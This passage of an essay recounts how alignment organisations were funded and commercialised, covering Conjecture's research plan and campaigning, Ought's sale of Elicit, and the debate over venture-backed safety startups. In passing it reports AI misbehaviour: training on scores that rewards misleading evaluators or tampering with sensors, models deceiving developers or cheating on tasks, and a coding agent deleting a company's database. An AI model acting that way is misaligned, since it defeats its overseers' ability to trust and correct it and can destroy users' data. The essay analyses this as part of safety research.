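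The second phase was CTAC, a programming language for giving instructions to language models. The inspiration was a language mathematicians use to write computer-checked proofs, in which a single command can try a step and restore the earlier state if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted AI programs to have similar commands, and new ones that would let a system review its recent work or turn a successful series of steps into a reusable program. They called CTAC an early proof of concept that was far from complete.

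The third phase would combine many such programs into a larger system. Leahy and Alfour's example was Voyager, an earlier research project in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved the programs that worked and used them as parts of new ones, so it gained abilities without any change to the underlying model, and people could read what it had learned. But its library became untidy, with a sensible program for making a chest kept alongside a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture planned to have people review such programs before, during and after they ran, with tools to speed up the review.

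The fourth phase dealt with knowledge that has to be inside the model. Ideally, Conjecture would first train an "empty" language model on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time, check what the model had concluded from each, and undo any addition that went wrong. Leahy and Alfour said this was too expensive for them and invited readers to fund it. Meanwhile, their researchers trained existing models further and tried to predict what the models would learn. One aim was to stop a model from picking up human psychology from programmers' comments in code.

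Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative but said they had made significant progress and thought they knew how to finish it. They offered little evidence for these claims. Developers could try Tactics and CTAC, which shows that the first two phases produced working software, but the roadmap reported no experiment on whether programs built this way were safer, more predictable or more capable than ordinary ones. It also said Conjecture had built debugging tools that looked inside neural networks but weren't ready for release.

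### Verbalize and the offers to businesses

In early 2023 Conjecture released its first product, Verbalize, which transcribed recorded speech and was sold to individual consumers. The critics found it easy to use but thought it no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. Otter.ai, Fireflies.ai and other companies already sold similar services. In June 2023 the critics saw no commercial success, which they attributed to Verbalize's recent launch.

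About a third of Conjecture's team, or roughly seven people, was working on products, according to an outside estimate that Conjecture did not correct. Research and products became harder to separate after 2023. The transcription product had little to do with alignment, but Tactics was both a product and the first phase of the research plan.

Conjecture next sought business customers, advertising an Applications Team on its website that would turn its research into tools and install them for large firms. It offered demonstrations on request and promised customers data privacy and oversight of how the system worked. In a later version of the offer, which centred on Tactics, the company said it was looking for new partners and building custom systems with "select enterprise partners".

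Neither offer named a customer or gave a revenue figure. The wording suggests that some businesses were at least trying the technology, but companies often describe unpaid trials as partnerships. In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were still inviting developers to join an early test of the platform, so Tactics was probably not yet earning much.

### Would investors push Conjecture into the race?

The critics had predicted in June 2023 that Conjecture would probably get stuck developing products and eventually decide to build larger language models to make a profit. They reasoned that it would need a path to profit before it could raise more money, because many of its investors seemed to have little interest in alignment. Its products would probably run on language models, and a competitor could easily copy a successful product and improve on it by using a stronger model, such as OpenAI's.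 Conjecture would then have to train equally strong models, which would add to the race between developers, or rent them from its competitors, which would give them revenue.

The critics saw a precedent in EleutherAI, which Leahy had helped found. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing power and then sold access to EleutherAI's released models. The critics guessed that the wish to please such sponsors had kept EleutherAI's safety research small. They considered the danger from Conjecture much smaller than that from Anthropic.

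The commenter who had defended Conjecture's research objected to the first step, saying that people who had worked there had told him the investors understood its mission and were fairly sympathetic to it. Rohin Shah replied that without stronger evidence, one should assume that venture investors want profit. The investors' sympathy may matter less than either of them supposed, since even a sympathetic investor may be unable to fund a company indefinitely.

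Conjecture's leaders answered that the critics had misidentified the cause of the race. They said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because those companies' leaders had always wanted to, not because investors or the market demanded it. As evidence they cited Anthropic's latest presentation to investors, in which the company announced a much larger model and predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would pull too far ahead for others to catch up.

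The presentation only partly supports this view. It supports the claim that Anthropic's leaders wanted to build very large models, but Anthropic was using that ambition to attract money, which suggests that investors were willing to reward it. The reply also explained why frontier developers were racing, while the critics had asked what would happen to a smaller company that ran short of money. Its founders might feel pressure to join the race even if they didn't want to.

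The early steps of the prediction were fairly accurate. Conjecture turned to products, although its founders had planned some from the start, and Verbalize faced strong competition from the day it launched. Conjecture also came to rely on other companies' models. Tactics let developers choose between model providers, so Conjecture was closer to renting its competitors' models than to building rival ones.

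The critics' prediction did not come true. Conjecture rejected unlimited growth in model size in its July 2023 explanation, and by December 2024 it was adapting existing models because it couldn't afford to train the kind it wanted. This is only weak evidence that an alignment company can resist commercial pressure. The critics had imagined a company with a promising product and enough money to compete, and Conjecture seems never to have reached that position. Its founders opposed the race and still controlled the company, but they also lacked the money to join it, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed out if they could have afforded to compete.

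### Campaigning and Leahy's departure

Conjecture campaigned publicly throughout these years. By June 2023 Leahy was speaking often to British policymakers and journalists, and had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In its reply to critics, Conjecture urged people to push for a ban on developing superintelligence. The company also had a standing offer to debate anyone who disagreed with it. The critics worried that Conjecture's alarming language could damage the field's credibility with governments. They also passed on reports that the company had overstated its standing among safety researchers, but outsiders could not check the reports because the sources had asked for confidentiality.

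Leahy took the same message to the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023. Around then he worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, to persuade governments to pause the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). He and Alfour wrote that they had discussed pauses with politicians, investors and business contacts. In 2024 they published *The Compendium* with Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi, who had both worked at Conjecture, and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder. *The Compendium* argues at length that advanced AI threatens humanity.

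The campaign and the research plan supported each other. Cognitive emulation was slower than training ever larger models, so it had little chance of becoming the normal way to build AI while other developers were free to race ahead. Leahy and Alfour accepted this in their 2024 roadmap, which assumed that society would choose not to build superintelligence. They told the reader who had asked whether they were counting on lawmakers that, in effect, they were. This made Conjecture an unusual investment, because the value of its technology depended partly on governments restricting the rest of the industry. In the roadmap, they also compared the spread of low-quality AI material to a cancer and added sarcastically that this sounded like a great thing for venture investors to fund.

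In a March 2026 retrospective on Conjecture, Leahy said the project was coming to an end. That year he went from being its chief executive to being US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent systems and asks the public to support one. Leahy has publicised the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress. According to his post, it was the first American bill to propose such a ban.

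Leahy's announcement does not establish that the company has been dissolved, and it is unclear who has run it since he left. An undated profile on the job site Built In lists 17 employees in London, compared with at least 22 in June 2023, and describes a business that sells cognitive emulation to large firms. The profile may well predate his departure. If Conjecture closes without finding a buyer, its investors can recover at most what remains after it pays its debts.

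## From Ought to Elicit: a nonprofit lab becomes a company

Elicit sells a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. It began as a project of Ought, a nonprofit laboratory that Andreas Stuhlmüller founded to work on a gap in AI training. Developers can train a system if they can measure success or easily judge its answers. In an early talk, Stuhlmüller said he also wanted help with questions where they can do neither, such as whether to have a medical procedure or what risks an AI system poses.

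Ought's idea was factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into steps small enough for a person or a model to answer each one without knowing much about the rest. Owain Evans, one of Ought's directors, wrote on LessWrong that the lab wanted to learn whether two proposals for aligning powerful AI could work. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants, and the next assistant learns from the combined answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Both proposals are meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do, and require people to judge a large question through small pieces of it.

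Donors concerned about alignment paid for this work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, first gave $525,000 in 2018, then $1 million in 2019 and almost $1.6 million in 2020. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and sat on Ought's board, made his own grant at the same time as the first. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, it made the 2019 and 2020 grants because it considered factored cognition relevant to alignment.

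### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested the idea on people before turning to models. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim using several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

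Each judge saw only one step of the case. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Overall, it classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or about 69%.

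Even that modest result depended on choices Ought made after seeing the data. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so Ought had to choose how to combine them and what threshold the combined figure had to meet. The 69% came from the best settings, while two other plausible settings gave 59% and 55%.

A simpler version, with quotations placed directly under the main claim and no subclaims, reached 65%. Ought could not tell whether the difference between 65% and 69% was real. This left open whether adding layers of small steps lets people judge harder questions, and factored cognition is useful for alignment only if it does.

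Some of the errors came from each judge's narrow view. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had finished college. Anyone who read the whole review would have understood this, but the second expert could not find a short quotation to show it. Ought hoped that larger trees of claims, and rebuttals in the experts' own words, would fix such problems.

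### Why supervise the steps?

By 2022 Ought was applying the idea to language models. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* contrasts two ways of building AI. Developers can supervise outcomes, adjusting the whole system until its final results score well, or they can supervise the process, building the system from steps that people understand and checking each step. *The spectrum* (2022), a fuller version of the argument, compares supervising the process to building the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though nobody had launched one like it before.

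Ought's main example was reviewing scientific literature. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements could first make the question precise, then search for studies, discard those that tested a different kind of person or had a high risk of bias, and combine what remained. A reader can check each step, but can't easily check a bare answer of "yes, take them".

Ought saw two advantages in this. People could use AI for policy decisions, long-range forecasts and alignment research, where good data on outcomes may arrive decades late or never. The systems would also be harder to corrupt. Training on a score will eventually favour misleading an evaluator or tampering with a sensor if that raises the score more easily than doing the job well. A step that developers train only to do its own small job is not under the same pressure.

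In a public Q&A in August 2022, a reader objected that the small models might be misaligned, and that a collection of them might become very effective at the wrong thing. Ought replied that a small model with a narrow task is easier to verify, and that reducing hidden computation helps even if developers can't eliminate it. It conceded that some training on final results was unavoidable.

Ought acknowledged a more practical weakness in supervising a system's process. Developers can almost always raise a system's score by training all its parts together on the final result, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. This had happened in both computer vision and language processing. Supervising the process would therefore matter only if it produced systems good enough that people chose to use them, so Ought needed a working example.

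### The research assistant

Ought had built a software library for forecasters, but concluded that for many questions the bottleneck was the research behind a forecast. So in 2021 it developed Elicit to help people review empirical studies. About 1,500 people a month were using Elicit by April 2022, and about 10,000 by August.

Ought argued that it needed a product because its alignment research required people who cared about careful reasoning and wanted to apply it to real problems. Its staff also liked building things and learned faster from users. They hoped that if Elicit outperformed its rivals, other developers would copy its design whether or not they cared about safety.

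For a while the same work served both the product and the research. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described a method for improving Elicit. The developer starts with a simple chain of steps, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, finds the step that failed, fixes it or splits it into smaller steps, and repeats. Ought also released a free tool that displays every step, so developers can see where an answer went wrong.

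In one test, the system had to determine whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph and passed it to an OpenAI language model. On papers held out for testing, the new chain of steps raised the share of trials classified correctly from 71% to 98%. It also raised the share of placebos described correctly from 25% to 65%, though that comparison used only 20 trials.

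Reppert and colleagues had designed part of the chain to imitate their own reasoning, by listing the groups in the trial and then checking whether any of them received a placebo. That part contributed almost nothing to the improvement in classification, nearly all of which came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of trials correctly, although it described only 10% of the placebos. Breaking up the task clearly helped, but mostly because it let the model use more of the paper. This is weaker support for Ought's theory than it appears from the headline figures, because the theory was about making the reasoning itself open to inspection.

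### Selling the project to a new company

In April 2022 a reader asked whether Ought should put less weight on commercial success and more on safe design. Ought answered that, as a nonprofit, it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product" and would pursue one only as far as that served its mission. That August it was experimenting with user donations and thought it might later launch more commercial spin-offs, but about a year later it sold the whole project.

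Ought had been funded almost entirely by donations. Its largest donor by July 2022 was Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, with $5 million, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The Future Fund collapsed that November. A tax return reproduced by Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofits' filings, shows that Ought later returned or reversed a $3.5 million contribution from the year to February 2023. The public version of the return omits donors' names, but the Future Fund is the most likely source, since no other donor on the forum's list had given that much in total.

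The loss left Ought short of money. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, which collects the organisation's tax data, records net assets of $5.7 million in February 2023 and spending of $3.1 million over the previous year. Without the $3.5 million, Ought had about $2.2 million, enough for eight to nine months at that rate. Elicit was also becoming expensive to run. Information technology made up more than a third of Ought's spending in the following year.

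The board's public explanation did not mention a shortage. Ought (2023) said that a separate company could raise money and expand the work, and that the sale was also a prudent financial decision for the nonprofit, given the value of the shares it would hold. The conversion went as follows:

1. In May 2023 Ought changed its bylaws. Until then Stuhlmüller had been its sole member, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. These rights passed to the board, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt joined it.
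2. In August Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as Ought's chief executive. Stuhlmüller went on to run Elicit.
3. Evans, Christiano and Cotton-Barratt decided to sell Ought's intellectual property to the new company. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers, obtained an independent valuation, and stated that they had no conflicting interest in the buyer.
4. Most of the staff moved to Elicit, which registered as a public benefit corporation. Ought received shares in it.
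5. On 25 September 2023 the board announced the sale and said it expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years.

The first three steps matter because US tax law forbids a charity from enriching the people who control it. If insiders move a charity's assets into their own company, the company must pay at least what the assets are worth, in cash, shares or something else of value. Otherwise the insiders may have to make up the difference and pay a penalty tax. Charities usually protect themselves by leaving the decision to directors with nothing to gain and by getting an outside valuation, and Ought did both. Its conflict-of-interest policy also required the board to assess whether such a deal was fair and to settle any conflict without the interested person present.

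Outsiders still can't judge whether Ought got a fair price, because the board did not announce the valuation or the size of the stake. Ought's income from services jumped from $4,000 to $795,267 in the year of the sale, but the return does not break that figure down, so it could include payments from Elicit, from Elicit's users, or both. Ought's balance sheet for February 2024 is almost entirely cash and has no entry for the shares.

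Earlier donors had paid for nearly all of what Ought sold. After accounting for the reversal, their gifts totaled about $11 million from Ought's first tax filing to February 2024. The grants with public terms were for general support, which normally lets the recipient decide how to pursue its mission, and no published description ruled out a sale.

The timing was awkward for at least one funder. In July 2023, two months after the change to the bylaws, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) listed a general-support grant of $358,000. The institute described Ought as building Elicit and doing research to promote the supervision of AI systems' processes, to avoid alignment risks. By the end of September, Ought had stopped doing most of this itself. The institute may well have known about this change in advance, but its description of the grant contains no sign of it.

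### Investors, users and prices

Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding as it became independent. Fifty Years, a fund that backs companies built on new science and technology, led the round. Four other funds also invested, as did individuals including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The round was more than twice the current median for seed funding and nearly as much as donors had given Ought in total.

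In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation in a Series A led by the venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork. Three of the seed funds invested again.

By its own count, Elicit grew quickly, from more than 200,000 researchers a month in September 2023 to more than 400,000 in February 2025. It has since reported over two million researchers in total, which probably includes people who have stopped using it.

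Elicit offers a free version and has charged $12 a month for its Plus plan, $49 for Pro and $79 per person for teams. Its most ambitious feature, launched in February 2025, automates parts of a systematic review, a study that gathers and assesses all the research on a question. According to a library guide on the University of British Columbia's wiki, the feature searches for and screens up to 500 papers, extracts data from them and drafts a report. It is available only on the more expensive plans. Elicit claims that it cuts the time needed by up to 80% without losing accuracy.

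Elicit gave no revenue figure with either round. If 1% of its 400,000 monthly users had paid for a subscription, they would have brought in about $580,000 a year on the Plus plan or about $2.4 million on Pro. For the Series A investors to make a tenfold return, Elicit would have to be worth at least $1 billion, so subscriptions from individual academics were unlikely to satisfy them. With the Series A, Elicit said it would expand beyond academic research and help organisations in every industry make evidence-based decisions. The customers it named were a diagnostics company and a consulting firm.

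### Did the mission survive?

In 2022, Ought set two measures of success for Elicit. It should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, and it should be built from steps that people can understand and supervise, so that the field could learn something about safe designs for very advanced AI.

Elicit repeated the first aim almost unchanged in both of its funding announcements but left out the second. In 2023 the company planned to spend its money on the product and the team, and was hiring product managers and software engineers. It mentioned alignment only to note that some of the individual investors had expertise in it. In the 2025 announcement, Elicit promised to bring the "transparency and systematicity" of its literature reviews to other decisions, a goal at least partly related to the old idea.

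Companies write such announcements for customers and recruits, so they don't fully show what the staff were doing. But the contrast with Ought is large. In its last four years as an active laboratory, Ought published the film-review experiment, the case for supervising processes, a tutorial on factored cognition and the software from the placebo study, all meant to help alignment researchers.

Elicit kept part of Ought's method by showing supporting quotations beside the data it extracts, so users can check each item. This makes the answers easier to trust, but it does not change how developers train the underlying models. Even when Elicit was part of Ought, it ran partly on a model that OpenAI had trained.

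Other researchers took up the broader idea. By early 2023, a team had compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematical word problems. The team included Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind, who had commented on a draft of Ought's 2022 argument. Supervising the steps produced correct reasoning more often but required more human labelling. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a later analysis, traces the idea partly to Ought and notes that by January 2025 the idea was also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

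Elicit's defenders can answer that the product itself is the contribution. Ought had argued that AI would get better at persuading people and holding their attention by default, because success at those tasks is easy to measure. It concluded that someone had to make AI equally good at helping people find out what is true and plan ahead, including the people who govern AI and try to align it. At the time of the sale, Ought's board added that it might be important to keep this ability as advanced as technology allows, which is an argument for raising a lot of money. Elicit made the same case in 2025, warning that AI could transform the economy as early as 2027 while institutions lacked the tools to cope.

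Readers had been questioning this reasoning since 2022. One doubted that better planning would make powerful people more careful, since they often neglect even dangers that experts can foresee, such as pandemics. Another pointed out that a general tool for good reasoning would also help someone design military robots. A third asked whether speeding up research was wise if that included research on making AI more powerful.

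Ought replied that if Elicit proved useful enough to accelerate AI development, it would be just as useful for safety research. But the balance between the two depends on who uses the tool. Many of Elicit's early users worked in biomedicine, psychology and economics, and its 2023 announcement named Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI among the places where people used it. Ought admitted in 2022 that it was not yet serving safety researchers well and said it would concentrate on them, but three years later the company was planning to serve everyone. Elicit may benefit science considerably, but most of any benefit to alignment would have to come through the small part of science that deals with alignment.

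Investors don't account for all of this shift, since Ought moved from experiments on reasoning to building a product in 2021, while donors were still paying for everything. But as a nonprofit, Ought could value Elicit partly for what it taught alignment researchers, and it could have kept the product small. Elicit has much less room to do either as a company that has sold shares at a $100 million valuation.

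Ought's shares could still pay for alignment research. Its board said Ought might resume activities if Elicit does well and returns profits to its investors. The Series A probably reduced Ought's percentage by about a fifth, so a 10% stake, for example, would have become roughly 8%. If Ought holds common stock and the investors have the usual liquidation preferences, Ought would receive nothing from a sale at $31 million or less. In a $1 billion sale, an 8% stake would be worth $80 million, about seven times what donors gave Ought.

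## The argument for founding more alignment companies, 2023–2026

Elicit grew out of a donor-funded laboratory. From late 2023, other writers urged people who care about alignment to start companies with venture capital from the beginning. Four texts make most of the case, and their writers all stood to gain if readers agreed.

The earliest is *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, a list of eleven kinds of business that Ho (2023) published in December. Eric Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. He told readers he would start an organisation in the new year, and went on to co-found Goodfire.

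In May 2024 a group from the consulting company AE Studio argued more generally for alignment startups in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, posted by vaniver (2024). Ho had commented on the draft. AE Studio hoped to launch alignment startups of its own, and the post advertised consulting jobs there and invited wealthy investors to ask about startups the company knew of. Vaniver disclosed that he and his husband held a stake in OpenAI and investments in other AI startups, and said he would happily give them up if it meant being alive in a few decades.

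Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote the third text, *How profits can drive AI safety*, in 2025. He names three companies he considers promising and discloses that his Safe AI Fund has invested in all of them. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and an incubator for founders, published the fourth, *AI Safety Needs Startups*, in March 2026. Lysander Mawby, who was building a safety company, wrote it with Josh Landes, who worked for BlueDot.

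None of the four sets out the case as a list, but it rests on five premises:

1. Venture investors have far more money than donors.
2. Their money adds to grants and does not replace them.
3. Customers for safety products exist, or soon will.
4. Serving those customers requires work that also reduces the most serious risks from AI.
5. A company that succeeds gains staff, money and influence that it can use for safety.

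Most of the disagreement is about whether what alignment companies sell has any bearing on serious risks. If it doesn't, a company could raise money, find customers and grow, and still do nothing for alignment.

### How much larger is venture money?

BlueDot puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025, roughly 475 times what Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, gave for AI safety that year. One startup it mentions, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest safety donors give in a year. An older post, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, compared $67 billion of yearly investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety, or about 270 times as much.

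These ratios do not show how much an alignment company can raise. Most of that money went to companies that investors expect to profit from building or selling AI. BlueDot does not present Flapping Airplanes as a safety company. Elicit raised $31 million over two rounds, about as much as the nonprofit FAR.AI secured from donors in 2025 alone.

Venture money has a clearer advantage for organisations that need to grow very fast. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn (2026) expected that safety organisations could soon spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated research, and guessed that venture investors would provide such sums faster than donors. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests frontier developers' models for extreme risks. He too had an interest, since he published the argument alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a company.

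Grant money has also become less scarce since Ho wrote that a company's growth need not depend on "donor generosity". Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the company's seven founders have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, though many employees cannot sell or donate most of their own shares until spring. Only some of this will go to AI safety. One model, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates about $6.8 billion a year strictly for safety, or about 17 times Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. But most of that money would not be available until 2028, and the estimate depends on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the Anthropic founders' wealth. The technology site TNW notes that funding for independent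 scrutiny of AI developers now depends on those developers' valuations. Venture funding for safety startups probably does too, so a crash could cut off both at once.

Carol, a writer at the donation platform Manifund, urged people not to choose the nonprofit form by default. A grantmaker at the philanthropic adviser Longview replied in 2026 that the advice to founders should change, because there may never have been a better time to start an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that lack of money held grantmakers back. She thought they might be more worried about funding poor or harmful projects, and that more money would not make them faster. A colleague at Manifund complained of weeks or months lost while each funder asked why another wasn't paying.

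Carol also weighed the tax advantage of donations. A donor taxed at 37% can give $100 before tax or $63 after it, so a charity can receive about 59% more at the same cost to the donor. She argued that growth matters more. If becoming a company gives an organization an additional 10% chance of growing tenfold, its expected size rises by 90%. The calculation depends on that 10%, which she offered as an illustration, and assumes that a company ten times the size does ten times as much good.

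### Does it add to grants or replace them?

Startups would add to the field if they brought in money and people that would otherwise have stayed out. Ho hoped to attract a different pool of talent. Vaniver and his co-authors thought safety companies might draw staff and capital away from companies that ignore alignment, and would suit engineers who lack the skills for independent research.

Companies may keep their findings to themselves, but BlueDot argues that the research would otherwise not exist. It says this holds only under the same assumption, that companies add people to the field instead of hiring them from nonprofits.

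Several companies started with existing teams. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit. Apollo Research and Luthien, a smaller organisation, both began as nonprofits and became public benefit corporations in 2026. Luthien said it converted because its accelerator accepted only for-profit companies and because grants came too slowly for a fast-moving market. In these cases donors paid to build the team and investors paid to expand it. The change helps alignment only if the work added by the expansion outweighs whatever the original team stops doing.

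Investment and grant money also overlap. Ralston's fund and Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants for AI safety, both invested in Apollo's seed round, according to Apollo Research (2026). Coefficient Giving has begun to buy shares too. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects to make several such investments over the coming years, although grants remain its main tool and any gains go to the Against Malaria Foundation. When a donor can choose between a grant and a share purchase, some of the money that reaches startups might otherwise have gone to nonprofits. Apollo relies on both kinds of funding, since donors still pay for part of its research and its policy work.

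### Who will buy?

Ho made the most specific forecast. Comparing AI with finance and cybersecurity, he guessed that a "mid to high single digit" percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance. Ralston also made a comparison with cybersecurity, which he called a $300 billion industry. Hobbhahn noted that IT security is about 5–10% the size of the IT market, but thought the figure for AI safety could be much lower if alignment turned out to be easy, or much higher if alignment became the main obstacle to using AI.

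It is too early to say whether Ho was right, because his forecast covered the coming decade and nobody in this debate has measured the share. Hobbhahn's range does not independently confirm the forecast, since both men reasoned from the same industry. Even if risk and compliance spending grew to that size, much of it would go to privacy, bias and record-keeping.

Ho's description of the market in 2023 has held up better. He thought frontier developers mainly wanted outsiders to attack their models to find weaknesses, evaluate them and label data. He expected few customers, but thought each might pay a lot. In January 2025 the founder of an evaluation startup described a similar market in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*. The market was still very small, the buyers were often researchers at AI laboratories or in government, and the founder advised charging more. Later that year a founder considering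 a company to automate safety research wrote in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* that it was hard to find a large market for important safety work outside cybersecurity and evaluations.

Ho also expected the next generation of models to bring AI agents into businesses and create new safety problems there. By early 2026 Luthien was citing the rapid spread of coding agents as a reason to hurry, and Apollo was building software to monitor them. Apollo reported fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations but gave no figures. Hobbhahn expected wide demand for monitoring but admitted that nobody had yet verified this in practice.

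Demand for safety may also come too late. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (April 2026) argues that companies pay for safety when accidents, lawsuits and regulators make it expensive not to, as happened with cybersecurity. Character.AI, for example, announced new safety features only after families sued over young users' deaths. If buyers wait for losses, they will pay to prevent only the kinds of harm that have already happened, and no one would pay to prevent a first catastrophe unless laws or insurers gave them a reason to.

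### Do buyers want the work that matters?

Hobbhahn, the best-known critic of Ho's post, later changed his mind. Commenting on it in 2023, when Apollo was still a nonprofit, he described two ways a company could drift from its mission. It might build a product only to pay for research, then keep moving talented staff to the product because the company's survival depended on it. Or it might set out to evaluate the most capable models and find that many more customers would pay for evaluations of ordinary ones. He thought founders could easily persuade themselves that each step would eventually help the mission, and that by then they would have investors and employees who had joined only for the product.

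Ho agreed that a company's way of making money should fit its mission, and added that its governance, culture and investors mattered too. Another reader said Hobbhahn's advice assumed that researchers had another source of money. Many did not, the reader argued, and their alternative might be to work a day job and do alignment research at night.

By January 2026 Hobbhahn thought that customers' needs had moved closer to the serious risks. Since late 2024 researchers had observed early forms of behaviour that they had previously only predicted, such as models that deceive their developers or cheat on their tasks. Ordinary customers had started to meet such problems too, for instance when a coding agent deleted a company's database. He saw two ways in which a product for them could help with more dangerous systems:

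- Some methods work on many problems. A technique that reveals what a model is computing could help a bank find an error and help a developer find a hidden goal.
- Some protections work against several threats. Limits on who can reach sensitive files stop a dishonest employee, and may also stop a misaligned model.

The argument depends on future systems resembling current ones. Hobbhahn wrote that anyone who thinks alignment mainly needs new theory should reject it, and that theoretical research and most policy work should be done outside companies. His view of demand had changed since 2023, but he still feared that companies would drift away from safety work, for almost the same reasons as before. A company that sells safety tests to frontier developers may find that the developers pay more for capability tests, or for environments in which to train stronger models.

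Ralston conceded that purely profit-driven solutions were unlikely to deal with some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten humanity's existence, and that these dangers need public investment and sustained alignment research. If he is right, his argument supports companies that make AI more secure and trustworthy, but gives little reason to fund alignment research with equity.

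BlueDot answers that nonprofits have bad incentives too. Researchers may chase prestigious publications or try to please grantmakers, and can spend years on the wrong problem before anyone notices. Sales give a company quicker evidence that somebody wants its work. BlueDot considers mission drift useful when the original mission was a mistake.

But customers can correct only the mistakes they notice. Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, argues in a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* that donors usually want to improve the world, while customers want to improve their own lives immediately. A business can tell within days whether a tool catches false statements in its reports, but after years of using a tool meant to detect when a model is hiding its intentions, it might still not know whether the tool works. Revenue is therefore good evidence about everyday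 reliability but much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

BlueDot's historical examples have a related weakness. WhatsApp gave its users encryption that other people had invented. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, but it could afford to because it made its money selling cars. If a young alignment company whose main asset is a new safety technique did the same, it would be giving away what its investors had paid for.

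### What do investors reward?

Founders also have to please investors, often before they have any customers. A commenter on the 2024 post warned that founders who choose projects for their appeal to investors will favour ones that merely look promising. He added that many founders copy the risks investors like to take, although a founder usually has only one company to lose. Another reader said he had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals, a business plan they had put off and their duties to investors conflicted.

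Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, agreed that startups might pursue what attracts investors at the expense of the most useful work. He hoped to recruit investors who cared about AI safety and would therefore think longer term. But this weakens the claim that venture money is plentiful, because the $190 billion belongs mostly to investors who want ordinary returns. Conjecture reportedly failed to raise the money it needed from sympathetic investors. A founder who accepts only patient, like-minded investors may have as little money available as one who relies on alignment donors.

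The 2024 post also suggested that each safety startup give the others a tiny part of its equity, so that a founder whose own project failed could still profit if another succeeded. Suppose that 50 startups each put 2% of their shares into a pool owned equally by all the founding teams. If one became worth $10 billion and the rest failed, the pool would hold $200 million before dilution, or $4 million for each team. The arrangement was meant to free founders to try projects that would probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The post predicted far larger sums, because advanced AI might make the economy grow enormously.

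Such a pool would reduce the founders' risk, but investors would still own most of each company and want the same things from it as before. It would also give every founder a financial interest in whichever company became most valuable, even if that company had done little for alignment.

### Would better tools speed up AI?

A tool that makes AI more reliable also makes it more profitable to use. One reader suggested to Hobbhahn that if businesses use less AI because it is unreliable, his monitoring software may increase sales by catching mistakes, and so increase investment in stronger models. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful. But he thought they were very unlikely to advance the most capable models, since frontier developers already had hundreds of people working on that. The reader replied that not all of those people were building monitors.

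Vaniver and his co-authors similarly argued that a few startups would add very little to the pace of AI progress, because far more researchers work on making AI capable than on aligning it. They also cited their own survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the view that researchers should avoid any alignment work that might make AI more capable. One co-author guessed in the comments that voluntary restraint slowed AI progress by at most 5% while probably halving progress in safety. He did not explain how he reached these figures, and admitted that such comparisons were hard to estimate.

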